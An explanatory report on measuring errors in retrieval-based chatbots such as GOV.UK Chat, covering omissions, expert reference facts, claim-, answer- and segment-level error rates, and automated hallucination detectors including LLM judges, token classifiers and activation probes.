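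Automated judges may have instructions to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a faithfulness judge used in production to check clinical notes. Under that prompt, leaving out information from the consultation transcript is not an error, and the judge must not flag it. The paper compares this with other wordings, including one that asks the judge to flag a missing diagnosis, medication, allergy or warning sign if it matters to the patient's care. The original rule makes sense for a measure of faithfulness, but an operator could easily mistake a high score for evidence that nothing important is missing.

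Longer answers don't reliably fix omissions, because a user can easily miss the decisive condition among many extra claims. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot answers on public services with reference answers based on GOV.UK. On average, Claude 4.5 Haiku made 16.6 more claims per answer than the reference, and Gemini 3 Flash made 5.4 more.

### How GOV.UK Chat answered tax questions

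The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. It asked common questions on subjects such as who has to file a tax return and who is exempt from new digital reporting rules. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

One question was whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. The chatbot replied that HMRC requires people to register for self-assessment, the system of annual tax returns, if their savings income exceeds £10,000. It added that other circumstances might still require a return, encouraged the user to check them, and briefly explained how HMRC collects tax from people who don't file. LITRG called the response comprehensive and useful. It was true, and about as complete as it could be for a user who had given only one fact.

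LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax, the tax on an asset's rise in value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot replied that none would be due. Under GOV.UK's own guidance, *Tax when you sell property*, someone who gives away a property must work out the gain from its market value, with different rules for gifts to a spouse, civil partner or charity. Suppose an owner bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000. The gain is £100,000 before costs and allowances, although the owner has received no money.

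The answer about the house is false as a general statement. It would be right for some people, because an owner who has lived in the house may qualify for full Private Residence Relief, which *Tax when you sell your home* describes. The chatbot neither asked about this nor mentioned it, so the answer is also incomplete. It is probably ungrounded, since the published guidance supports the opposite answer, but finding the cause would require the Government Digital Service's log. The search may have found the market value rule and the model failed to use it, or the search may have returned guidance on gifts between spouses, which the model then applied to a sister.

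In the last question, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back the winter fuel payment. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. With another £2,500 in taxable savings interest, the total would be £35,500 and the charge would normally apply. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG was concerned that a user might stop reading after the first line.

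This is mainly a failure of completeness, because the opening line lacks the condition that makes it true. The opening line also goes beyond its source, because nobody can work out a person's total income from their pension alone. A judge that reads the answer as a whole could pass it, since the threshold appears elsewhere in the answer. To catch such cases, an operator could require the condition to appear in the same sentence as the "yes" or "no".

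LITRG does not say how many questions it asked or give a score. It judged accuracy on tax to be lower than the 90% the government reports for all topics, but noted that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The three answers show which kinds of error occur, but can't be used to estimate how often.

Other outside testers found similar problems. The consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rental income, and the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning over £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, so the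 collection did cover them. The tax expert Dan Neidle also reported misleading answers about capital gains tax and the eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

### The argument from official sources

Defenders of services like GOV.UK Chat often argue that the answers are safe to rely on because they rest only on official sources. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised business owners "instant, reliable answers". Some users in research described in Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) went further, believing that answers "could not be inaccurate, because the information came from GOV.UK". Others thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or that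 they would spot any mistake.

For the conclusion to follow, five premises have to hold for the answer in question:

1. The search found the right passage.
2. The passage is current.
3. The answer follows from the passage.
4. The answer omits no condition the user needs.
5. The answer applies to this user.

The text's official origin somewhat supports the premise that the passage is current, but has little bearing on the other four premises.

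Finding the right passage depends on the search engine and on what the operator has put in the collection. The Government Digital Service reports that searching by meaning copes well with different phrasings but that some edge cases remain. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the collection leaves out HMRC's manuals, which contain more detailed tax guidance. That gap doesn't explain the answer about the gifted house, because the market value rule is on an ordinary guidance page. A reviewer can search the collection by hand to check whether the chatbot found the right passage, just as they would to find the search faults behind declined questions.

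The passage can be out of date even when the index is current. Automatic updates keep GOV.UK Chat in line with the website, but the website can lag behind the law. HMRC's information note on the winter fuel charge is dated 26 November 2025, more than seven months after the start of the first tax year the charge applied to. An operator can keep a list of recently changed rules and check the answers that depend on them. A clinic's list would need to include numeric thresholds in medical guidance.

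The faithfulness ratio tests only whether the answer follows from the passage. Citations are weaker evidence because a model can cite the right page and still misstate what is on it.

Missing conditions are a particular danger with government guidance because it is written for everyone. As Majithia and colleagues point out, a single page may give one instruction for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens. The model has to identify which conditions are relevant to the user, and so does anyone or anything checking its answer. A judge that only checks whether the passage supports the answer does not check whether the relevant conditions were included.

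A correct and complete account of a rule may still not fit the person asking. GOV.UK Chat has no access to users' personal records, so its answers can draw only on the personal details they type. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in a missing fact without saying so and then answered 41.1% of the time. The researchers had selected prompts with missing information, so the rate in live traffic could be quite different. The Open Data Institute found that Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard self-assessment deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. A reviewer can test for this by listing the facts an answer depends on and marking the ones the user supplied. For the heating payment, the user supplied the pension but not the rest of their income.

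Small failure rates add up across the five premises. If each premise held 97% of the time when the ones before it held, all five would hold for only about 86% of answers (0.97⁵). The 97% is invented, and many of the failures would be harmless, but confidence in any one premise is not enough reason to be equally confident in all five.

The argument has some force as a comparison. A chatbot restricted to government guidance avoids the outdated or malicious pages that an open web search can return. The Government Digital Service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. Links to the source pages let careful users check an answer. After the designers improved the warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate. But users cannot safely rely on an answer by itself if they have to check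 it.

The user also bears most of the cost of an error. According to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC may have to stand by its incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to meet this test, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the guidance. In the Air Canada case, by contrast, the tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's error.

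### Scoring answers against experts' facts

To measure truth and completeness, an operator needs a record of what a good answer contains, and that record can't come from the chatbot's own search results. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, built one for farmers in Bihar, India. They work at Digital Green, the organisation behind the advisory chatbot Farmer.Chat. Their method has five steps:

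1. Software groups real questions from farmers by similarity, and the team gives priority to the most common groups.
2. Agricultural experts review a model's answer to each question, mark errors and missing details, and write a corrected answer.
3. An LLM breaks the corrected answer into "golden facts", each a single recommendation with the dose, timing or method a farmer needs to carry it out.
4. An LLM breaks the chatbot's answer into facts in the same way and matches them to the golden facts by meaning.
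5. A separate check looks for contradictions, such as a different dose or "do" in place of "do not".

The four reviewers each had five to ten years' experience. Two of them independently scored 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on choices such as organic versus chemical treatment, where more than one answer can be right. The work produced 11,966 corrected answers and 110,723 golden facts, about nine per answer.

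Singh and colleagues call their two main scores recall and precision. Here the terms apply to the facts in an answer, whereas a detector's recall and precision apply to the answers it flags:

fact recall = expert facts found in the answer / all expert facts for the question

fact precision = facts in the answer that match an expert fact / all facts in the answer

For example, the experts' answer on fertilising rice might contain five facts: apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, split it into two doses, give one dose 21 days after transplanting, give the other after 45 days, and make sure the soil is moist. A chatbot tells the farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare in two doses, early in the morning. Two of its three facts match the experts' answer, so fact precision is 67%. It gives only two of the experts' five facts, so fact recall is 40%, and the farmer doesn't learn how many days after transplanting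 to apply each dose.

Fact recall measures completeness directly, provided the experts listed everything that matters. Fact precision measures truth less directly. The advice about the early morning may be sound, but it lowers the chatbot's precision score because the experts didn't mention it. The contradiction check comes closer to finding false statements. If the experts recommend 0.5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water and the chatbot recommends 5 ml, the check reports a severe contradiction, since a tenfold overdose could damage the crop.

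The researchers used 1,197 questions kept out of training to test ordinary models and versions they had fine-tuned on the experts' facts. F1 is the harmonic mean of fact recall and fact precision.

| Model | Fact recall | Fact precision | F1 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% | 92.6% |
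| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 12,000 expert examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 90.9% |

These models are well behind today's, so the absolute figures are less useful than the pattern. Llama 3 8B had the highest relevance and fact precision of the models tested, yet it left out nearly 87% of what the experts thought a farmer should know. It scored this way because it gave very few facts per answer. An operator that tracked only relevance and support would have ranked it first.

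Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on the experts' facts almost doubled its fact recall. But its overall Ragas score fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and its score on FActScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Singh and colleagues suggest that general tools can't detect improvements in specialised knowledge. That may partly explain the lower scores, but fact precision also fell, from 64.3% to 53.3%. A score based on the share of supported claims would be expected to fall with precision, and it doesn't measure recall.

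Some of the improvement may also come from the form of the answers, because the researchers trained the models to write the kind of facts that the test looks for. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because four agronomists also preferred the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o Mini in a separate blind comparison. They saw both versions' answers to 308 questions and chose the fine-tuned version 65.9% of the time. They had to choose one, so this figure may overstate their preference.

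The evidence on dangerous errors is weaker. On 200 questions about pesticides, the contradiction rate was 3.2% for the ordinary models and 1.4% for the fine-tuned system, or roughly six contradictions against three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

GDS has a similar set of test questions with "ideal answers", which it uses to score factual precision and factual recall separately from groundedness. An operator should check how such a tool defines recall. Majithia and colleagues count the claims in an answer that the reference supports, divide by the number of facts in the reference, and cap the result at 1. If the reference has five facts and the answer makes five supported claims about only three of them, recall is 1 even though two facts are missing. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the answer for each expert fact in turn.

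Averages can also hide the worst answers. On Majithia and colleagues' measure, which combines precision with their version of recall, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Most of its answers came close to the reference, but a minority scored low enough to pull the mean down.

### Why references cover only part of live traffic

Experts can't write a reference for every question. Singh and colleagues gave priority to roughly 20% of question types, which made up 70% of the volume. If the hypothetical service with 10,000 answers a day had the same mix, about 7,000 answers would belong to a type with an expert reference and 3,000 would not. The two groups may have different error rates. A chatbot that does well on common questions can still do badly on rare ones, which may well have less guidance behind them.

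A reference may not fit every question of its type either. The right time to harvest depends on the crop variety, the weather and the market, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini had its lowest average F1, 44.6%, on that topic. For vegetables, which vary widely and had fewer training examples, its F1 on harvest timing was 22.7%. Two people can ask the same tax question about a gifted house and need different answers because only one of them has lived in it.

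Reference answers also go out of date. Singh and colleagues estimate that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to treatments change within one to three years. New crop varieties replace old ones, and shifting rainfall makes planting calendars unreliable. Majithia and colleagues expect their reference answers to be outdated almost as soon as they release them, because GOV.UK changes constantly. A chatbot scored against an outdated answer can lose marks for giving the new rule and gain them for repeating the old one.

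An operator can limit this by storing the source and date with every expert fact and suspending the fact when its source changes. Singh and colleagues link their automatically generated facts to the source documents so that they can review the affected facts when a document changes. A person still has to look up the answer to any question that has no valid reference.

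## Measuring errors by answer, claim or segment

Once a reviewer or detector has found errors, the operator has to decide whether to count them by answer, claim or segment. The same errors can look rare or common depending on the unit. An answer is everything the chatbot sends in one reply. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. A segment, also called a span, is a marked stretch of the answer's text, from a few characters to a sentence.

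*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about the rules for a free trial. According to the source passages, only new users are eligible and they must verify their identity. The chatbot replies with one sentence containing five claims: the policy applies to all users, verification is not required, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can get one 7-day extension, and the trial includes priority email support. The passages contradict the first two claims, support the next two and do not mention email support.

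| Unit | Result | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 wrong answer | Deciding whether to release it |
| Claim | 3 of 5 claims wrong | Comparing error rates when answers differ in length |
| Segment | 3 marked stretches of text | Showing a reviewer or a repair program where to look |

An answer is sent or held back as a whole, so that decision needs a single verdict. Yu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it contains any unsupported claim. A team deciding whether to release a new version of the chatbot can add up these verdicts over a test set. Marking the wrong segment lets a reviewer go straight to "verification is not required", and a repair program can rewrite those words without changing the correct 14 days. Yu and colleagues' tool also attaches the source sentence that contradicts the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

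### How a low claim rate becomes a high answer rate

Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. All *n* claims in an answer are then right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the claim error rate *p* is 1.5% and errors are independent, the probability that a 15-claim answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.985¹⁵, or about 20%. The probability is 7% for an answer with 5 claims and 36% for one with 30.

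Without assuming that errors are independent, an operator can't work out the answer error rate from the claim error rate alone. If 1.5% of claims are wrong and every answer has 15 claims, the share of answers with an error can be anywhere from 1.5% to 22.5%. It is 1.5% if the errors all fall in answers where every claim is wrong, and 22.5% (15 × 1.5%) if no two errors fall in the same answer.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for eight legal RAG systems. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. The six rows below all show results from systems using BM25, a search method that matches words. The last column applies the formula to the average number of claims.

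| Law and model | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| GDPR, Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 29% |
| GDPR, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| GDPR, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 39% |
| Civil code, GPT-5 | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Civil code, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |

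On the GDPR, Mixtral's error rate per claim is more than twice GPT-5's, but their error rates per answer are equal because GPT-5 makes many more claims. GPT-4 has a lower error rate per claim than Llama but a slightly higher error rate per answer.

The formula overestimates the answer rate in every row, and by far the most for Llama on the civil code. Das and colleagues' counts show that this happens because hallucinated claims cluster in the same answers. Of Llama's 168 answers, 91 had no hallucinated claims, 33 had one and 44 had between two and five, for a total of 154 hallucinated claims. If those claims had been scattered at random, only about 62 answers would have had none.

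Errors bunch together partly because some questions are harder than others. Llama's claim rate on the civil code was 13.4% for general research questions but 35.1% for questions that required it to recall a specific legal fact. A single mistake can also cause several more. One test question was how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A model that accepts the premise may then describe the registry, the deadline and the procedure, and all those claims will be wrong.

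The close match for GPT-5 on the GDPR is partly due to how the study averages. The published claim rates seem to be averages of each answer's rate, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. Dividing GPT-5's 51 hallucinated claims by all its claims gives about 1.9%, from which the formula predicts an answer rate of 29%, well above the actual 20.1%. An operator should therefore measure the answer rate directly instead of calculating it from the claim rate.

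Das and colleagues also publish "strict" rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts. For several systems, the strict rate is higher than the ordinary rate. This should be impossible if contradictions are a subset of hallucinations, so the strict rates are hard to interpret.

On the 71 GDPR questions in a separate set written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with BM25 gave much shorter answers, averaging 5.2 claims. Its answer-level error rate barely changed, from 20.1% to 22.5%, but its claim-level error rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2%. Reporting only the answer-level rate would suggest that the system did about as well on both sets.

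Some developers now publish both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does so in its safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an LLM judge with web access that looks for errors in answers to deliberately difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones.

Readers still need to check that the claim and response figures count the same kind of error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that 12.7% of claims by the older model o3 were incorrect and that 22.0% of its responses contained a *major* incorrect claim. o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per response, or nearly nine claims in total, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. Some of the gap between 70% and 22.0%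 may exist because errors cluster in the same responses, but the response figure also leaves out minor errors.

### What counts as one claim

The error rate per claim depends on the software that splits answers into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares several such tools, including Claimify, which extracted 12,533 claims, and DnD, which extracted 29,036. Much of the difference came from how the tools decided which sentences contain a checkable claim. Claimify found checkable claims in 58% of sentences and DnD in 97%. If both sets of claims contained the same 300 errors, the error rate would be 2.4% with Claimify and 1.0% with DnD.

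An operator can compare claim-level error rates over time only if it keeps the same splitter, with the same model and instructions. When it has to change the splitter, it should run the old and new versions on the same answers for a while.

Padding an answer also lowers its claim-level error rate. If an answer has five claims and one is wrong, the rate is 20%. Adding five true but useless claims lowers the rate to 10%, even though the user still receives the same wrong claim.

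Yu and colleagues split answers into claims one sentence at a time, so that each claim stayed linked to the sentence it came from. When they split the whole answer at once, detection was about as accurate, but they could no longer trace an error to its sentence.

### How RAGTruth marks segments

Much of the work on segments builds on a dataset that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, created from 17,790 responses by six language models of 2023. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Annotators read each response beside its sources, marked the exact words that the sources contradicted or did not support, and gave each segment one of four types:

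| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

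The label "subtle" describes the kind of departure from the source and is a poor guide to harm. In another example, the source praises a bar's happy hour and the response adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm, which the researchers class as subtle. An invented opening time for a benefits office could make someone miss a deadline, so an operator needs to grade severity separately.

In one question-answering example, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response advises an appointment between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures. The annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" as an evident conflict. Both 20 and 32 appear in the source, so a program that only looked for numbers missing from the source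 would not catch the error.

Two annotators marked each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of segments, since two people can agree that an answer is wrong and still mark different words. Responses with considerably different markings received a third review.

Even when annotators agree, they may both have missed an error. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers re-annotated 408 of the responses, the number of marked segments rose from 86 to 865. Some of that increase may come from dividing errors into smaller pieces, but Yu and colleagues' review of a larger set also found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as were originally labeled. Whole sentences are not easy to label either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training, and 89%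 when two agreed.

RAGTruth has an extra label for text that the sources don't support but that may be true. In the question-answering part, 846 of the 2,927 segments (29%) have this label. An operator that uses the same label can report hallucinations and likely factual errors separately from one set of annotations.

Niu and colleagues also found that longer answers contained more errors. In question answering, the shortest third of responses averaged 0.21 marked segments and the longest third averaged 0.87. The segments tended to come near the end, where a hurried reviewer may pay less attention.

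### Scoring the overlap

To test a detector that marks segments, researchers compare its marks with the annotators' marks, character by character. Precision and recall here apply to characters of text. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, give the standard definitions:

span precision = characters marked by both / characters marked by the detector

span recall = characters marked by both / characters marked by the annotators

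span F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators marked 40 characters as wrong, the detector marked 60, and 30 characters are in both sets. Precision is 30/60, or 0.5, so half of the text the detector marked was fine. Recall is 30/40, or 0.75, so the detector missed a quarter of the wrong text. Span F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6.

The score also depends on how researchers combine answers. Suppose one answer has a 200-character error that the detector marks perfectly, and another has a wrong amount, 7 characters long, that it misses. The two answers score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. Pooling all the characters first gives 0.98 because the long error outweighs the short one, even though the wrong amount could be the error that costs the user money.

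Averaging span F1 across answers can hide missed errors when most answers are clean. Span F1 is undefined for an answer if neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything, and Dong and colleagues count that case as 1 when they train their detector. If an operator used the same rule on a service where 3% of answers contain an error, a detector that never marked anything would average 0.97. Span F1 is more informative if the operator calculates it only on answers that contain an error and counts false marks on clean answers separately.

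### Errors that segments handle badly

#### A wrong number in a correct sentence

Suppose a chatbot tells a pensioner, "You keep the payment if your total income is £53,000 or less." The threshold is £35,000, so only the 7 characters of "£53,000" are wrong. A detector that marks the whole 61-character sentence has perfect recall but only 11% precision, which gives a span F1 of 0.21. A reviewer could still use that mark. Dong and colleagues note that when a segment is very short, being off by one token (a word or part of a word) can cut F1 from 1.0 to 0.2.

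The claim is a better unit here because the whole statement about the threshold is false. The length of a wrong segment is also unrelated to the harm it can cause. "5 ml" of insecticide is ten times as much as "0.5 ml", but the two differ by only two characters, so the share of an answer's characters that are wrong is useless to an advisory service.

#### A missing exception

When the consumer group Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about rental income, the answer left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. Every claim about the allowance can pass a claim-by-claim check despite this omission, and a check of segments has no wrong words to mark. Marking the sentence about the allowance would direct a repair program to change text that is already correct.

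A reviewer should instead record the omission against the whole answer, along with the missing condition and the source passage that contains it. Noting where the condition belongs would help a repair program insert it. If the omission makes a sentence false, as in "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", the reviewer can also mark that sentence.

#### Two true sentences with a false implication

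In an invented example, a chatbot tells a user, "Some part-time workers qualify for the allowance. You told us that you work part-time." Both sentences are true, but most users would conclude that they qualify. If this user's savings are over the limit, they don't qualify. Checking each claim separately would find no error, and an annotator who marked either sentence as an error would be marking a true statement.

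Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes, telling the same events in a different order so that the new version implied false causes. They then tested whether automated checks scored the true summaries higher than the misleading ones. On this test, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, scored 50.5 using GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of any existing method they tested but still poor.

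The stories were much longer than most chatbot answers, and GPT-4o mini is well behind current models, so a newer judge may do better at reading the whole text. A better model would still miss these errors if it checked each claim in isolation, because the errors are in how the claims relate to each other. The order of steps matters in advice too, for example when a farmer has to wait between spraying and harvest.

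*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that models sometimes combine true facts about different people or things with the same name into one false paragraph, which claim-by-claim scores overrate. A benefits chatbot could do the same with two grants with similar names. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text into claims can lose what the text implies, even when each claim remains true.

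One remedy is for the reviewer to write down what a reasonable user would conclude from the answer and check that conclusion as an additional claim. If it is false, the error belongs to the whole answer, and the reviewer can link the two sentences that produced it.

#### Disputed boundaries

In the ultrasound example, the annotators marked 58 characters. A second person might reasonably mark only "20 and 32", which is 9 characters. Both would have found the same error, but scoring one against the other gives a span F1 of 0.27. It helps to give annotators a clear rule, such as marking the shortest stretch whose correction would make the sentence true, but they will still apply it differently.

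Scores also differ because researchers choose different units. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) converts RAGTruth's character labels to tokens so that long words don't count for more. *CORTEX* (2026) uses a second dataset with labels only for whole sentences, and it treats every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. A detector could be equally useful on both datasets and still get quite different scores.

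An operator can use a simpler measure for its own service, the share of known errors that overlap with at least one of the detector's marks. It should also report the average length of the marks, because a detector that highlighted every answer in full would score 100%.

### Which unit to use on a dashboard

| Figure | Unit |
|---|---|
| Risk to users | Answers with at least one serious error, out of all answers |
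| Comparison of models or versions | Wrong claims, out of all claims, with the average number of claims per answer |
| Review workload, and the precision and recall of flags | Answers |
| Omissions and false implications | Answers |
| Kinds of error, such as amounts, dates and eligibility rules | Claims |
| How well the detector locates errors | Known errors that a mark touches |

The main figure should be the error rate per answer, because a user who acts on one wrong claim gets little benefit from the correct ones around it. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 answers a day, 300 answers (3%) contain a serious error. If answers average 15 claims and each bad answer has one seriously wrong claim, the service makes 150,000 claims a day and 0.2% of them are seriously wrong. A manager who saw only the 0.2% could easily miss that 300 answers a day give seriously wrong advice.

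Adjusting the answer rate, the main figure, for length would understate the risk to users, because a longer answer with the same claim rate gives them more chances to meet an error. The unadjusted rate does penalise long, thorough answers, and a chatbot can improve it, like its faithfulness score, by saying less. The operator should therefore report omissions next to it, to show when the rate has improved because useful content was cut.

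The claim rate helps explain why the answer rate has changed. If the answer rate rises after an update while the claim rate stays at 1.5%, the new version is probably writing longer answers, and the team can look for padding to remove. If both rise and the number of claims per answer hasn't changed, the claims have become less reliable.

Segments are most useful when shown to reviewers. The total number of marked segments is a poor headline metric because it can rise when annotators split one error into several pieces. The operator should still store each segment with its claim and source passage, so that whoever fixes the error can see which words to change.

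## How automated detectors find unsupported segments

Some automated detectors compare the text of an answer with the retrieved passages. Others use the language model's internal calculations. An operator can't see these if it rents a closed model through an API, a connection to another company's servers.

An invented example shows how the text-based detectors work. The search returns this passage from a council's website: "Homeowners can apply online for the insulation grant. Applications close on 31 March 2027." The chatbot answers: "You can apply for the insulation grant online. The deadline is 31 May 2027." A homeowner who trusted that date could apply up to two months late.

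### Splitting the answer into claims

Claim-by-claim checking, the method behind the Ragas faithfulness score, splits an answer into claims and tests each one against the passages. In the example, a language model would rewrite "The deadline is 31 May 2027" as "The deadline for the insulation grant is 31 May 2027", so that the claim makes sense on its own. The passages support the claim about applying online but not the claim about the deadline, so the score is 1/2. The operator can see which claim failed, but not which words in it are unsupported.

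The checker can be an LLM or a smaller model trained for the job. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) includes two of these smaller models, MiniCheck and AlignScore. MiniCheck assesses whether a document supports a sentence. AlignScore splits the passages into chunks and scores each sentence against every chunk.

The overall score depends on how the software combines the verdicts. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector, lets the user combine scores by average, minimum, maximum or majority vote. If one claim out of 15 fails, the average is still 0.93, so an operator looking for serious errors should use the worst claim's score.

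The wording of the judge's instructions also affects what its score measures. *HalluScan* (2026) has its judge assess claims against the context "and general knowledge". That judge could pass a true statement that isn't in the passages, so its score wouldn't measure grounding.

This method needs only the text of the answer and the passages. It takes at least two model calls per answer, and many more if each claim gets its own call.

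### LLM judges that return segments

An LLM judge can instead read the question, the passages and the whole answer in one call and quote the unsupported words. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to treat the supplied context as the only trusted evidence, copy each unsupported segment word for word and give it a category. If the context supports the whole answer, the judge returns an empty list.

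For the grant answer, a good judge would return "31 May 2027" and label it a contradiction about time. Software then searches the answer for that text and finds it at characters 64 to 74. The search fails if the judge paraphrases instead of copying, as Kovács and colleagues saw in a small trial. An operator should log a failed match as an error in the check, because otherwise the answer will appear to have no unsupported segments.

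This takes one call to a fairly large model per answer and requires no training and no access beyond the text. Developers can also fine-tune a model for the task. FAVA, one detector that Huang and Lane tested, rewrites the answer with markers around the unsupported parts.

### Classifiers that label each token

A token classifier is a small model that labels each token of a text instead of generating new text. LettuceDetect, a widely used one, takes the passages, the question and the answer as a single input and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. Software then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above a threshold into a segment.

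For the second sentence of the grant answer, the probabilities might look like this:

| Token | The | deadline | is | 31 | May | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks only "May", and at 0.3 it marks the whole date. Either mark would lead a reviewer to the error.

Classifiers take little computing power to run. One that Kovács and colleagues trained has 307 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading chatbot's model, and it checks an answer in one pass. But it marks words without explaining why, and training such a classifier takes thousands of answers with the wrong words already marked. The researchers also trained it on at most 8,192 tokens at a time. If an operator has to cut long passages to fit such a limit, the classifier may mark a correct statement because the line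 supporting it is missing.

### Probes that read internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong. Building one takes four steps:

1. People or software label a set of answers as right or wrong.
2. The model processes each answer, and software saves the activations from a chosen layer.
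3. Software averages the activations over the answer's tokens, which gives one list of numbers per answer.
4. A simple statistical model, often logistic regression, learns a weight for each number.

To score a whole new answer, the probe multiplies the answer's numbers by the weights and adds up the results. Parchiev and colleagues also split answers into segments and score each one, so a probe can identify specific segments.

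Probing the chatbot's own model takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the activations as it writes. If that model is closed, the operator can have a separate open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) read the finished answer and probe that model instead. This takes an extra pass, and the activations show how the second model processed the answer, which may differ from how the chatbot's model produced it.

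### CORTEX: the same answer with and without the documents

*CORTEX* uses a separate open-weight model to measure how much the retrieved documents affect each token.

1. The model processes the question, the documents and the answer.
2. It then processes the question and the answer without the documents.
3. For each answer token *i*, software subtracts one set of activations from the other:

   Δ*h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(with documents) − *h*ᵢ(without documents)

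4. Documents can also influence a token through earlier words in the answer. Software therefore takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' differences and subtracts it. The weights αᵢⱼ show how strongly the model connects token *i* to each earlier token *j*:

   *c*ᵢ = Δ*h*ᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δ*h*ⱼ

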